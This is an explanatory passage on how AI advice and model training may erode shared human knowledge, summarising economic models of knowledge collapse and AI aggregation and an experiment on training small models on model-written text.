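The experiment covered only part of a feedback loop. The researchers did not train a new program on the judgements of people who had acquired the bias, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing, levelled off or shrunk. The program was also much simpler than a chatbot, and judging blurred impressions of faces is quite different from having an opinion about immigration, where people have reasons, loyalties and years of experience. The result is most relevant to quick judgements that people make often and seldom check, such as whether a job application looks promising.

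### Knowledge that nobody bothers to find

A population can lose knowledge even if its AI is unbiased and gives excellent advice. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to know whether the congestion charge means she should change her delivery times. If she investigates, she learns what suits her own shop and something about how the charge works that helps other shops. If an AI tells her the best times, she may make a better decision today, but she doesn't need to investigate, so neither the other shopkeepers nor the AI learn what she would have discovered.

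*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which AI advice can erode the knowledge a community shares. In the model, people need both this general knowledge and knowledge of their own circumstances to make good decisions. Their efforts to learn produce some of each, but nobody is rewarded for adding to general knowledge. When AI advises people about their own circumstances, they put less effort into learning, so they also add less to general knowledge. General knowledge encourages effort because it makes whatever people learn more useful. A fall in general knowledge can therefore discourage the effort needed to rebuild it.

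If people readily cut their effort when advice improves, the community can settle into one of two stable states, one with plenty of shared knowledge and one with none. Better AI advice makes the state with no shared knowledge more likely, and above a certain accuracy it is the only stable state. People's welfare is highest when the advice is moderately accurate.

Two remedies follow from the model. One is to make the AI's personal advice deliberately less precise so that people keep learning. This would be hard to defend to someone who needs the best advice now. The other is to get better at collecting and sharing what people find out, which in the model always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

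These results depend on how strongly people cut their effort, which the researchers assume rather than measure. They also assume at first that only people produce new general knowledge. When they let AI produce some of it, shared knowledge no longer falls to zero, although it can still settle at a low level. The danger is probably smallest in subjects where AI can test its own ideas, such as mathematics, and greatest for local facts that someone has to observe in person.

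The real-world evidence so far is suggestive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing a fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers publicly answer one another's questions, as people turned to chatbots. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, puts the fall in public knowledge sharing there at 25% but calls the evidence partial and says catastrophe is not guaranteed. Fewer posts don't necessarily mean less new knowledge, since many programmers ask questions that someone has already answered. It would be more worrying if the rare questions that nobody had asked before were now answered only in private chats.

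### One large model or several different ones?

Most of these problems would be smaller if people used sources that learned from different places. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a second economic model, which compares one AI for everybody with several specialised ones. In the model, people start with independent evidence and repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. An AI learns from everyone's beliefs and gives them a combined answer.

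Suppose two-thirds of the population belong to a majority group and one-third to a minority, and people listen mostly to their own group. All evidence is equally good, so the majority's evidence should have 67% of the influence on what everyone ends up believing. But in the model, its share is as high as 80% when the groups hardly mix, because members of the minority hear more from the majority than the other way round. If the majority also supplies more than 80% of the AI's training material, and both groups rely on the AI equally, the AI always makes the final belief less accurate.

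With light use of the AI, giving the minority extra weight in training helps when the groups are moderately separated. It overcorrects when the groups mix freely, and it makes the AI amplify the minority's views too much when they are very separate. Since nobody knows exactly how separate real groups are, the researchers looked for weights that would help across a range of conditions. They found such weights only when the AI updates slowly, because an AI that keeps up with current opinion learns from views it has recently influenced.

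Specialised AIs made beliefs more accurate on every subject than without AI when each one learned about a subject only from the group with first-hand knowledge of it. Replacing them with one general AI made beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. Everybody eventually agrees in this model, so it can show whether a consensus is accurate but not whether AI would divide people.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, found a similar advantage for variety when they trained models on text that models had written. They divided the same amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then repeatedly trained each model on a share of what all of them had produced. At first, a single model was best at predicting real text because it had learned from all the data. But it got worse quickly, and over ten rounds the group of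 four did best on average. The group of 16 started badly and improved over time. Adding 10% fresh human text each round slowed the decline, but having several models still helped.

These models had 125 to 350 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, while leading chatbots are thousands of times larger. No people used them, and predicting Wikipedia text well is not the same as getting facts right. The models differed because the researchers trained them on separate texts. Commercial chatbots learn from much of the same internet, so several brands may give the public less variety than these four models had.
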